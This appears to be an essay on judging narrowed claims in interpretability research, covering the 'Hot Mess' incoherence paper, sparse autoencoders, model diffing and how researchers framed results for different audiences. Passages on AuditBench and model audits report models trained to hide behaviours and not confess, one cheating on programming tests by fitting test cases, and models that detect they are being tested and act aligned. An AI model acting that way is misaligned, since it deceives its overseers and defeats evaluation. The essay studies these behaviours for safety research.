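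To measure this, they gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is 0 for a model that picks the same wrong answer every time, because its error is all bias, and 1 for a model whose error is all variance.

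The body of the paper gives good support to the abstract's claim about reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in tests that included science questions and programming. Harder tasks take longer, which alone could have explained this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

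The abstract omits a related result, that incoherence fell when the researchers allowed the models a larger reasoning budget. This effect was much weaker than the natural difference in incoherence between long and short attempts, but it complicates the abstract's prediction that more thought will come with more incoherent failures.

The dispute was mainly about model size. In the abstract, Hägele and colleagues write that the effect of size depends on the experiment, but that "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". For the same claim, they write "often" in the introduction and a figure caption, and "sometimes" in the summary at the start of the relevant section.

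Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, "though this last trend is noisy". The other support came from small models trained to imitate a mathematical procedure, and from a survey in which people ranked animals, AI models, humans and organizations by intelligence and coherence.

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that this was selective emphasis. By its author's count, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. The author also objects to using the imitation experiment as evidence about misalignment, because the smaller models failed when they couldn't follow the procedure, which doesn't show what a capable model would choose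 to do.

These are fair objections to "often", but the abstract is more careful. It includes the warning that the effect depends on the experiment, and "several settings" is accurate. The critic calls this sentence "technically true" in the opening summary but later calls the headline claim "basically false". The critic also says the evidence contradicts the companion blog post's statement that larger size "doesn't reliably reduce incoherence on hard problems". But the results for the hardest questions, including the critic's own reading of the Gemma 3 results, agree with that statement, so critics' summaries need to be checked against the evidence just as abstracts do.

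The abstract's last step is much harder to defend. Hägele and colleagues write there that their results suggest a future in which AIs sometimes cause industrial accidents but are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". Their measure can't support this, because it is a ratio. Some invented numbers show the problem:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
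| Smaller model | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 50% |
| Larger model, same tasks | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Larger model, harder tasks | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 80% |

Incoherence rises to 80% in both of the lower rows. In the middle row, the model is no more erratic than before but makes fewer systematic errors. In the bottom row, its systematic errors have doubled. A reader who knows only that incoherence rose can't tell whether the model now consistently pursues a wrong answer more or less often. Hägele and colleagues point out in the body that a model can make fewer errors and still be more incoherent, but the forecast is about harder tasks, where the bottom row is just as possible.

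The tasks are also very different from the pursuit of goals. Choosing the same wrong option in a science quiz is a systematic error, but it may reflect only a common misconception. The researchers did include safety questions that models answered in their own words, which was the setting closest to the forecast. Those questions had no single right answer, so bias was not well defined. The researchers could therefore report only how much the answers varied and couldn't calculate the ratio.

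A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues more generally that the experiments can't establish a conclusion about the particular models, because a plausible explanation unrelated to those models would predict the same outcomes. This is the likelihood-ratio problem again, but here the risk is that a positive result proves too little.

The mixed results do support a narrower claim, that models don't necessarily become more coherent as they become more capable. Some people who worry about AI have assumed that they must, and one commenter suggested reading the paper as a test of that assumption. Even a few flat trends on hard questions are evidence against it. If the team fell back on this narrower claim, it could make a good case that this was an honest clarification, because the words "scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence" are already in the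 abstract.

The critic also accused the paper of an "implicit motte-and-bailey" with the word "incoherence". The defensible meaning is the ratio, and the exciting one is the everyday sense, a muddled agent that can't pursue anything. The abstract uses both, giving the technical definition right after it describes a hot mess. Hägele and colleagues open the companion post with the everyday picture of an AI "taking nonsensical actions that do not further any goal". "Incoherence" is the kind of ambiguous word that Shackel described, and an honest researcher can slide between its meanings without noticing.

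The team's reply to the critic did not fit the accusation. They thanked the critic and agreed with some of the points. They conceded that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and noted that they had not studied other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and promised to revise both the paper and the post.

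The reply includes an admission that the word had suggested more than the ratio, so this is an acknowledged correction of the wording. In a motte-and-bailey retreat, the reply would have insisted that no one had ever meant more than the ratio. To check the promised revision, a critic can compare the new abstract with the January one to see whether the forecast about misaligned goals has changed along with the name of the measure. Changing only the name would fix the ambiguity but leave the unsupported forecast in place.

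## Can the narrowed claim itself be tested?

A narrow claim can be good science even if it appears in none of a team's old texts. Suppose the lie detector's team responds to the failed sales-pitch test by saying, for the first time, that the detector works only when the model itself represents a statement as false. The team should tell readers that this condition is new. But experiments nobody has run yet could test the condition and show that it is wrong. So whatever the old texts contain, a critic should also ask what future result would refute the narrow claim.

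### Rescues that can fail

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory has to rule something out. Anyone can save a refuted theory with an *ad hoc* rescue, which adds an assumption made up for the purpose. Popper objected that the rescued theory rules out less than the original did, but he accepted added assumptions that make a theory easier to test.

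Astronomy has an example of each outcome. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier defended the theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and he calculated where it should be. Astronomers in Berlin looked there in 1846 and found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Proposing it was still as legitimate as proposing Neptune, because astronomers knew where to look for it.

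Imre Lakatos preferred to judge a whole series of changes to a theory. In "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970), he called a series *progressive* if each new version predicts something that the old one gave no reason to expect, and at least some of those predictions come true. He called it *degenerating* if the changes only account for failures that have already happened. Lakatos also thought a degenerating programme could recover, so any verdict on a recent change is provisional.

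Some defences could explain away any failure. Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman (2011), in "Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms", describe arguments that people bring in from outside a belief system to make it more or less invulnerable to evidence. A psychic might say, for example, that their powers never work when a sceptic is in the room. The nearest equivalent in alignment is the reply that critics didn't use the method skilfully enough. This is often true, since new methods are hard to use well. But it becomes an immunising strategy when no amount of skill would count as enough. Defenders can avoid this by saying what would count as a competent attempt before anyone makes one.

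### A cube and a picture frame

Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which he first published in 1963–64, is a dialogue between a teacher and some pupils about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. They count the corners $V$, the edges $E$ and the faces $F$. For a cube,

$$V-E+F=8-12+6=2$$

A pyramid with a square base also gives 2 (5 − 8 + 5), and the pupils conjecture that every polyhedron does. Then somebody thinks of a picture frame made of four bars. Each of the four joints has 4 corners and 4 edges, and each bar adds 4 long edges and 4 faces. That makes 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces:

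$$V-E+F=16-32+16=0$$

One pupil says that a frame isn't really a polyhedron and changes the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". Another response is to keep the definition and list the exceptions, so that the theorem holds for all polyhedra except frames and any other counterexamples found later. Neither response explains why the theorem fails for the frame.

A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails. In the proof, you imagine a hollow polyhedron made of rubber, cut out one face, and stretch the rest flat on a table. You then draw diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so $V-E+F$ stays the same. Next, you remove the triangles one at a time, working inwards from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still doesn't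 change. The last triangle gives $3-3+1=1$, and putting back the missing face makes 2.

A rubber picture frame won't lie flat after losing a face, because it still has a tunnel through it. The pupils therefore add the missing condition to the theorem, which now covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat after losing a face. Another counterexample leads them to require that no face has a hole in it. The theorem is narrower than the conjecture, but it explains the frame and applies to solids that nobody in the classroom has thought of. Mathematicians eventually found a formula for the excluded solids too. With $g$ tunnels, the total is $2-2g$, so a frame with two windows should give −2.

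The lie detector's team could respond in the same three ways:

| Response | Picture frame | Lie detector that misses sales pitches | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine the word | A frame is not a polyhedron | Sales talk is not lying | None, since the team can redefine the next failure too |
| List the exception | True except for frames | It catches lies, except in sales pitches | It works everywhere else, for no stated reason |
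| Build in the missing condition | True if the surface stretches flat | It catches statements the model represents as false | It catches a false price even in a sales pitch, and misses invented horoscopes if the model doesn't represent them as false |

All three kinds of claim occur in disputes about real methods. One commenter redefined what an SAE feature was supposed to detect by suggesting that it tracks "schmarmful intent", but also proposed a test. Someone who says that a failure concerned only one layer or one SAE is listing an exception. Wen and colleagues built in a condition when they wrote that their labelling method works only for concepts that are "salient" to the model.

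A condition like that is testable only if someone can check it without running the method. If the only evidence that a concept is salient is that the method found it, the claim is just that the method works when it works. The lie detector's team would likewise need a way to find out what the model represents as false without using the detector.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues also include a condition in their claim, recommending SAEs mainly for discovering unknown concepts. They sort the evidence by whether the concept is an input or an output of the task. The tests that SAEs lost began with a chosen concept, whereas in the successes the concept was the answer to a question, such as what makes people click on a headline.

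The other main success that Peng and colleagues cite is from a 2025 study of a language model's inner workings by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. The model wrote the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and then a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the second line began, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. The team used a close relative of SAEs rather than SAEs themselves. Peng and colleagues don't mention any comparison with a simpler tool, so the study is evidence that the technique can discover things, but not that it does so better than the alternatives.

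They posted the first version in June 2025, when the negative results and both main successes were already public, so sorting those results correctly doesn't test their rule. With so few results, many other rules would have sorted them equally well. But the same five people had already published a method for discovering concepts with SAEs in February 2025, so they didn't invent the discovery half of the claim to escape the DeepMind post that came out the following month.

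The condition is more than a list of exceptions because it comes with reasons. SAEs lose information, which hurts when the task is to detect something. Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable feature does less damage in discovery. Once a feature has suggested that surprise attracts clicks, researchers can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without the SAE, which will reveal whether the suggestion was wrong.

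This is a good argument about false leads, but it doesn't help with missed concepts, because nobody can check a suggestion that the SAE never made. The claim that SAEs are good at making suggestions also needs a separate test, even if each suggestion can be refuted. That test has to compare SAEs with the best alternative on new discovery tasks.

Such a test is fair only if people can tell which tasks count before they see the results. Peng and colleagues help by defining an unknown concept as one that the researcher can't specify in advance as the answer to the question. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it attracts clicks.

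In another footnote, they treat concepts that a language model proposes as "known beforehand", in a comparison with a different kind of classifier. If SAEs lost a discovery contest to a language model, a defender could borrow this usage to claim that the concepts had been known after all. That would be monster-barring, and the definition based on what the researcher can specify rules it out.

### How the claim changed before publication

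The June 2025 version was titled "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts". Peng and colleagues shortened the title to "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns" for the 2026 conference version. They also dropped "cleanly" from the abstract's claim that the distinction "cleanly separates" the negative results from the positive ones.

The new version also says that SAEs may have potential with known concepts after all, citing "increasingly positive results." This is a reasonable response to new evidence, which Peng and colleagues identify, but it makes their position harder to refute. In June 2025, a clear win for SAEs at steering or detection would have counted against that position. By 2026, they could accept such a win without revising their position, so only the half about discovery could still be refuted.

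A new section on alternative views covers two objections: that the most important problems involve known concepts, and that the distinction is too strong because SAEs may be useful for both kinds of task. It omits the objection that would be most damaging, that simpler tools may be just as good at discovery.

### Hypotheses from text

The February 2025 method comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It starts with texts and an outcome for each, such as headlines and their click counts. A standard language tool turns each text into a list of numbers, and an SAE breaks those lists into features. A statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then reads texts in which a selected feature is active and describes what they have in common. One resulting hypothesis was that headlines mentioning surprise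 or shock get more clicks.

Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much can go wrong in the last step. Suppose the outcome $Y$ lies between 0 and 1. Let $Z$ stand for whether the feature is active and $\hat Z$ for whether the description fits the text. Write $S$ for the gap between the average outcome with and without each of them. Then

$$S(\hat Z)\;\ge\;S(Z)-\delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly the description matches the feature. For rare features, $\delta$ is close to 1 minus whichever is lower, the description's precision or its recall. So if active and inactive texts differ by 0.30 in average outcome, and precision and recall are both at least 0.9, texts that fit the description must differ from the rest by about 0.20 or more. A predictive feature with an accurate label therefore gives a predictive hypothesis. The proof doesn't show that an SAE will have such a feature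 in the first place.

Movva and colleagues tested this with an experiment on headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews. Their method generated 60 hypotheses, of which 45 were statistically significant, compared with 24 for the best of three competing methods. It was also more than ten times cheaper than recent methods based on language models.

This is direct evidence about discovery, with baselines, but it can't count as a successful prediction because it came before the claim it supports. Competing methods may also have improved. Movva and colleagues explain that methods that simply prompt a language model could show it only a few examples at a time, but that limit has loosened since early 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), by other researchers, adapts the method's feature-selection step to account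 for other variables that a researcher specifies. This suggests that people find the method useful, but it doesn't show whether they could do as well without an SAE.

The experiments also concern discovery in text, which is different from discovering what a model is thinking. A hypothesis about headlines is right or wrong regardless of what happens inside the network that suggested it. But someone who wants to know whether a model planned a rhyme needs the feature to correspond to something the model uses.

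### Two rounds of comparing models

Model diffing, a newer use of SAEs, is closer to AI safety. When a company updates a model, the model's behaviour may change in ways nobody thought to test for. Model diffing searches for these changes by giving the old and new models the same prompts and comparing their answers. Because the changes are unknown in advance, this is a discovery task by the position paper's definition.

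Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried it six months after the June preprint. They fed the answers to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used an SAE with 65,536 features to record which concepts were present. Then they looked for features that were active more often in one model's answers than in another's. They found, for example, that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other leading models did. On average, the differences they found were larger than those found by two methods based only on language models, and those methods cost two to eight times as much.

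The researchers also hid ten artificial texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found them only some of the time, and its answers changed with the order of the texts. These results count in favour of the prediction. The authors include Nanda and Lewis Smith, who had both worked on DeepMind's negative results, so they aren't uncritical enthusiasts.

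In the same study, SAEs matched or beat the baselines at retrieving texts with a given property. This result doesn't fit the June 2025 wording, because the person searching has already chosen the property, which makes it a success with a known concept.

Nanda was also involved in the next study, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), which compared an adapted version of the SAE method with an improved language-model method. In the improved method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group. Both methods generated hypotheses from the answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and the team checked those hypotheses on another 500.

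Kempf and colleagues also found a weakness in the way earlier work had kept score. If a hypothesis applies to a share $f$ of the answer pairs and names the right model in a share $a$ of those, the difference in frequency is

$$f\,(2a-1)$$

A pattern that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.10, the same as a pattern that appears in every pair and is right 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. Jiang and colleagues used this kind of score to show that SAEs found bigger differences. The new study reports $f$ and $a$ separately, along with language models' ratings of how interesting and abstract each hypothesis is.

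The two methods were about equal on frequency, accuracy and interest. Both detected that a model finetuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Both methods found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, though the SAE method described this as more pipe and hyphen characters. The SAE method was better at detecting an increase in mathematical notation.

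In another test, the team used a model finetuned to assume its user was female. Neither method discovered this. The assumption hardly showed in the model's answers, so no method that uses only the answers could have done much better.

This is the best available test of the discovery claim, and the predicted advantage mostly disappeared once the baseline improved. SAEs remained competitive, a better result than in most tests on known concepts. The scoring doesn't include cost, so the savings that Jiang and colleagues reported may still hold. It also covers only the hypotheses each method produced, so it can't show which method missed more.

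### Looking for hidden behaviour

One use that Peng and colleagues recommend is discovering undesirable behaviour in language models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* on 56 models that they had trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess when asked. One model was biased towards Russia's interests, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. An AI agent questioned each model, sometimes with the help of an extra tool, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The team counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

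The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, had the target continue them as plain text outside the usual chat format, and returned all the results to the agent. SAEs gave "little benefit on any target model type".

SAEs made a clear difference in one case. The agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards questions about AI policy. Three other tools found the same bias in 14 or 15 runs, and two of them needed no access to the model's activations. A defender could accurately quote the SAE result as proof that SAEs uncover hidden behaviour while leaving out that other tools did better.

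A defender could also blame the agent. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. The SAE flagged features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents improve. Their agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

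Researchers can test this defence by giving the same SAE output to a stronger agent, or to people, and checking whether the success rate rises more than it does with other tools. If it does, the missing condition is that the investigator must be good enough to interpret SAEs. A defender who blamed the investigator again after each new failure would be immunising the claim against evidence. A different objection is that the SAEs were trained on the original Llama model, before the team trained in the hidden behaviours, so they may have lacked features for those behaviours. Training new SAEs on the altered models would show whether that matters.

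### What the sanity checks add

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, made by packing 3,200 random features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if the SAE had learned one pointing in nearly the same direction. In the February 2026 version, the better of two SAE designs recovered 297 features, or 9%.

In the artificial data, some features were active far more often than others, and the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the common ones. This matters for discovery because an auditor is often looking for something rare, and the later checks that Peng and colleagues rely on can't recover a feature the SAE never learned. Still, the SAEs recovered 297 features without being given any of them, which is a kind of discovery, so the result doesn't refute the claim that SAEs can reveal something new.

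Two of the comparisons with partly random SAEs don't test discovery. In the probing test, researchers chose the concepts in advance, such as the sentiment of a review. In the editing test, they tried to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. Both tests use known concepts, so a defender of the discovery claim can set the results aside.

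The interpretability test is harder to dismiss. If even partly random SAEs have features with sensible labels, a sensible label is poor evidence that a feature matches one of the model's own concepts. This is a much bigger problem for claims about what a model is thinking than for hypotheses about headlines, which researchers can check against click data.

Korznikov and colleagues have since narrowed their own claim. In the February abstract, they concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version covers four designs, including one that did far better than the others and recovered 99.9% of the features in a simpler setting where all were equally common. The team now describes its findings as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Critics' claims need the same test as defenders', and this one does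 fairly well because the team names a result that would count against its doubts. It writes that a new design that clearly beat the partly random SAEs would be stronger evidence of real feature learning.

The same comparison could also test the discovery claim. Researchers could repeat the headline experiment with a partly random SAE in place of the trained one and count the significant hypotheses. If the number fell sharply, the learned features would be responsible for the original result. If it stayed near 45, the method would still be useful for searching text, but its success would not be evidence that SAEs discover the concepts a model uses.

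## Is the wide claim made again later or to other audiences?

A team can narrow its claim to something testable and still make the old, wide claim in its next funding proposal. Returning to the wide claim turns the narrowing into a motte-and-bailey retreat, so a dated example of it is the most direct evidence a critic can find. The example needs to come from after the refutation, because earlier texts can't show whether the team gave up the wide claim.

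This evidence takes time to gather because teams make their widest claims on particular occasions, such as a product launch, a funding round or a policy hearing, and there may be only a few of these a year. Silence also takes time to mean anything. Suppose that a team which had only pretended to give up its wide claim would repeat it on a share $r$ of such occasions, each independent of the others. The chance that it stays silent on all of $n$ occasions is

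$$(1-r)^n$$

If $r$ is 0.3, a team that still holds the wide claim has a 70% chance of not making it on one occasion and about a 12% chance of not making it on any of six. One paper with a modest claim is therefore poor evidence that a team has changed its mind, but modest claims across six launches and funding rounds are fairly good evidence. Readers don't need to wait for later occasions if the team is already making both claims to different audiences.

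### Following a speaker

1. Write down the narrow claim in the speaker's own words, with its date.
2. Collect what the same speaker said afterwards in papers, interviews, funding announcements, policy statements and system cards, which are the reports companies publish about how they tested a new model.
3. Add each statement to the claim record and compare its scope and strength with both the wide claim and the narrow one.
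4. If a statement is as wide as the old claim, check whether it is about the present or the future, and what evidence the speaker gives for it.

The same speaker has to make both claims, because colleagues often disagree. If a researcher narrows a claim on a forum and the company's chief executive later makes a wide one, neither has gone back on their own claim. A company is responsible as a single speaker only for what people say in its name.

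Step 4 is needed because two innocent kinds of statement can look like a repeated claim. Suppose the team has conceded that its lie detector works only on trivia questions. If its website still says "The detector catches lies" a year later, the team is repeating the refuted claim. "We want to build a detector that catches every lie" states an aim, which the failed test doesn't contradict. "Our new detector caught 90% of the lies in 500 sales pitches" makes a wider claim again, but based on new evidence, and the team should publish it if the figure is right.

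Both innocent kinds can still mislead. A team may support its aim by citing the old successes and leaving out the failure, or its new evidence may come from a different method with a similar name.

### What Nanda told different audiences

Within a few months of DeepMind's negative results, Neel Nanda spoke about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to specialists, in *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control* on 27 March 2025, and to the general public, in a mid-2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a popular podcast. He returned to the subject in a talk to researchers in December 2025, as the DeepMind team announced a change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

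| Date | Audience | On fully understanding models | On SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Specialists | "so hopeless" | One of several useful tools, "a lot better than nothing" |
| Mid-2025 | General public | "hasn't really panned out" | "a fairly useful tool", but no game changer |
| December 2025 | Researchers | Of no use in a recent safety test that Nanda admired | "pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses, beaten by simple methods on known concepts |

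The tone varies more than the content. At the March event, the first question was whether the team had given up on SAEs, and Nanda got a laugh by answering "Basically." He told 80,000 Hours that he had written the negative-results post "slightly provocatively" and that people had wrongly taken it to mean that SAEs don't work. Smith and colleagues had already written in the post that SAEs weren't useless and that they weren't committing to giving them up. Nanda's milder account was therefore consistent with the post, though someone could see it as a critic's version of the retreat, with a bold attack followed by a mild restatement.

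A record of the claims should list the outlet's words separately from the guest's. In the introduction to the interview, Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead". That is blunter than Nanda's phrase in the interview, though no blunter than what Nanda had told the specialists.

Wiblin also asked about a finding that probes could detect harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time. Nanda warned that listeners would "be a lot more impressed than they should be" and explained that the probes had detected harmful requests from users, regardless of what the model intended. But he accepted the percentage as "technically true". That figure presumably comes from the linear probe's AUROC of 0.999, which isn't the share of harmful requests that the probe caught. The heading over this part of the transcript still reads "Probes can cheaply detect harmful intentions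 in AIs".

Nanda did drop one caveat for the general audience. Sam Marks and others at Anthropic had trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, some of them with SAEs. At the March event, Nanda praised the experiment but called it "a bit of an unfair comparison", because researchers had spent a year getting good at SAEs and had put no such effort into debugging models from the outside. He added that they had since worked out how to match the winning team's result without SAEs. On the podcast, he listed the same experiment among the field's top successes, as a case of interpretability "uncontroversially doing something real". He said that the team with SAEs won so easily that its member in New York finished before the colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work, but he didn't mention that the comparison was unfair. The omission makes SAEs look better, and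 he was otherwise playing them down, so it hardly suggests a retreat. It does show that a speaker with a consistent message can still leave out qualifications for the public that he gives to specialists.

### Amodei's essay

In April 2025, a month after the DeepMind post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay for general readers. He gives Anthropic's goal for 2027 as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also bets strongly that within 5 to 10 years, or by about 2030 to 2035, interpretability will become an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. Quoting the 2027 goal as a prediction would overstate his confidence.

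There is a reasonable case that Amodei's essay repeats a refuted claim. He describes Anthropic as trying to build a tool that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", which is the old hope of completeness, and writes that recent breakthroughs have convinced him the field is on the right track. He lists SAEs prominently among the field's achievements and doesn't mention DeepMind's results. The newest breakthrough he relies on is the tracing of "circuits", the chains of features a model uses to get from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. This work uses close relatives of SAEs, and Smith and colleagues had written that SAE-based techniques were also unlikely to be a game changer any time soon. Amodei also had something to gain, since the essay invites readers to apply for jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and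 mentions that the company invests in interpretability startups.

One argument for the other reading is that the March results tested whether SAEs help detect a concept researchers have already chosen, whereas Amodei wants to find problems nobody has identified yet. His evidence for this is the hidden-goal experiment, which Smith and colleagues had themselves cited as a use of SAEs they were excited about. He also acknowledges limits. He writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at around 3%, and he concedes that there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

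The claims on record support this second reading. Anthropic wrote in its May 2024 announcement that its techniques "can provide" a test set for safety. Amodei later wrote in a footnote that interpretability "should function like the test set for model alignment", which again presents this use as a hope rather than an existing ability.

On the whole, the essay states a long-term aim and a forecast, and the March results refuted neither. It also can't be a motte-and-bailey retreat, because Amodei hadn't narrowed any claim beforehand. Marks had called SAEs "fancy clustering", but that was Marks's own opinion. Leaving out the March results is still a fault, because it makes the forecast look better supported, and general readers couldn't be expected to know that another leading laboratory had just had disappointing results with a technique Amodei was praising.

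The meaning of "interpretability" will matter when somebody checks whether the 2027 goal was met. Nanda uses the word for any attempt to understand a model by looking inside it, including with linear probes. By that definition, the probes' strong results in the March experiment brought Amodei's goal closer. But a reader who was promised an MRI might feel cheated by a set of simple classifiers, each trained to detect one known problem.

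Nanda responded to the essay in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He originally wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He then reread the essay, saw that this was "a stronger claim than Dario's post explicitly makes", and said so in a note at the top of his post. He also says in the note that he used to hold the view he was criticizing. Critics should likewise reread the source before they publish an accusation that a speaker has repeated a wide claim.

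The remaining disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool could find most of a model's problems and still fall far short of that, so Anthropic could meet its 2027 goal without proving Nanda wrong. Nanda and Anthropic disagree more about the MRI. Nanda doubts that human researchers will ever make interpretability truly reliable, but he isn't very confident of this, and he doesn't try to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

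### Wider claims on new evidence

The best support for a wider claim about SAEs would come from audits of models that companies release. In his December 2025 talk, Nanda admired an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had seemed perfectly aligned in Anthropic's tests because it detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference, after which the model no longer seemed to detect the tests, and they could try their evaluations again. The audit succeeded by looking inside the model, but by Nanda's account the field's long effort to reverse-engineer models contributed nothing to it.

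A newer method could easily confuse someone who searches audits for the word "autoencoder". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary English and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training gives a higher reward for a more accurate reconstruction. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the team supported its findings with independent methods. AI agents that used the descriptions also beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

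Subhash Kantamneni, one of the three lead authors, had earlier led the study in which SAE probes gave no consistent advantage on 113 tasks. The new paper doesn't revive the wide claim about SAEs, because its method has no sparse features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful to the model. Their results support part of Amodei's goal, detecting problems that a model doesn't disclose, but not the idea that SAEs can list all of a model's concepts.

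The most sweeping claim of 2026 comes from Goodfire, the company that had complained about unfair tests of SAEs. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the cases examined showed a neuron with one main function, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

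Here Cammarata widens the claim openly and on new evidence, calling the essay a working hypothesis and listing Cammarata's own 2019 work with Chris Olah among the misread evidence. The wider claim also doesn't help the case for SAEs, because a network that was never tangled doesn't need one to untangle it. The evidence isn't strong yet, and Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on where the thresholds are set. Korznikov and colleagues found sensible labels even in partly random SAEs, so someone should run the same count on a comparable baseline. The title also makes a far stronger claim than "working hypothesis" suggests. A critic should check whether Goodfire's later announcements to investors and customers include that qualification.

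Anthropic's position has moved since Amodei's essay. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus had historically been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the past year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down, and the need to explain recent incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. The team no longer presents full understanding as its main focus, but the update doesn't correct the old claim, because a team could change its priorities for these reasons and still believe that full understanding is possible.

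The 2027 goal is nearly due, although "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. Anthropic's system cards are the natural place to check whether the goal has been met. To show that interpretability detects "most" problems, a card would have to include the number of problems that other methods found and interpretability missed.

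## Does the narrowed claim still justify the funding and attention?

Whether a grant should be renewed is a different question from whether a retreat was honest. Redwood corrected its claims about adversarial training very openly, but that is no reason to fund more of it. If a team denies changing its claim, a funder has reason to distrust its figures and perhaps to fund someone else, but the denial doesn't change how well the method works.

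People also tend to confuse whether past spending was reasonable with whether to spend more. The first depends on what people knew when they spent the money, and the second on what they know now, regardless of how much is already gone. After a refutation, defenders often argue that the field was right to try, and critics argue that it should stop. Both can be correct, so the two sides can argue for a long time without disagreeing.

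### Putting numbers on the question

Funders can estimate what a research programme is worth by listing its possible outcomes, multiplying the probability of each by its value, and adding up the results. They should count only what each outcome adds to what people could do without it. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and value $v_i$, and the best alternative method would deliver $a_i$ of that value, the programme is worth

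$$\sum_i p_i\,(v_i-a_i)$$

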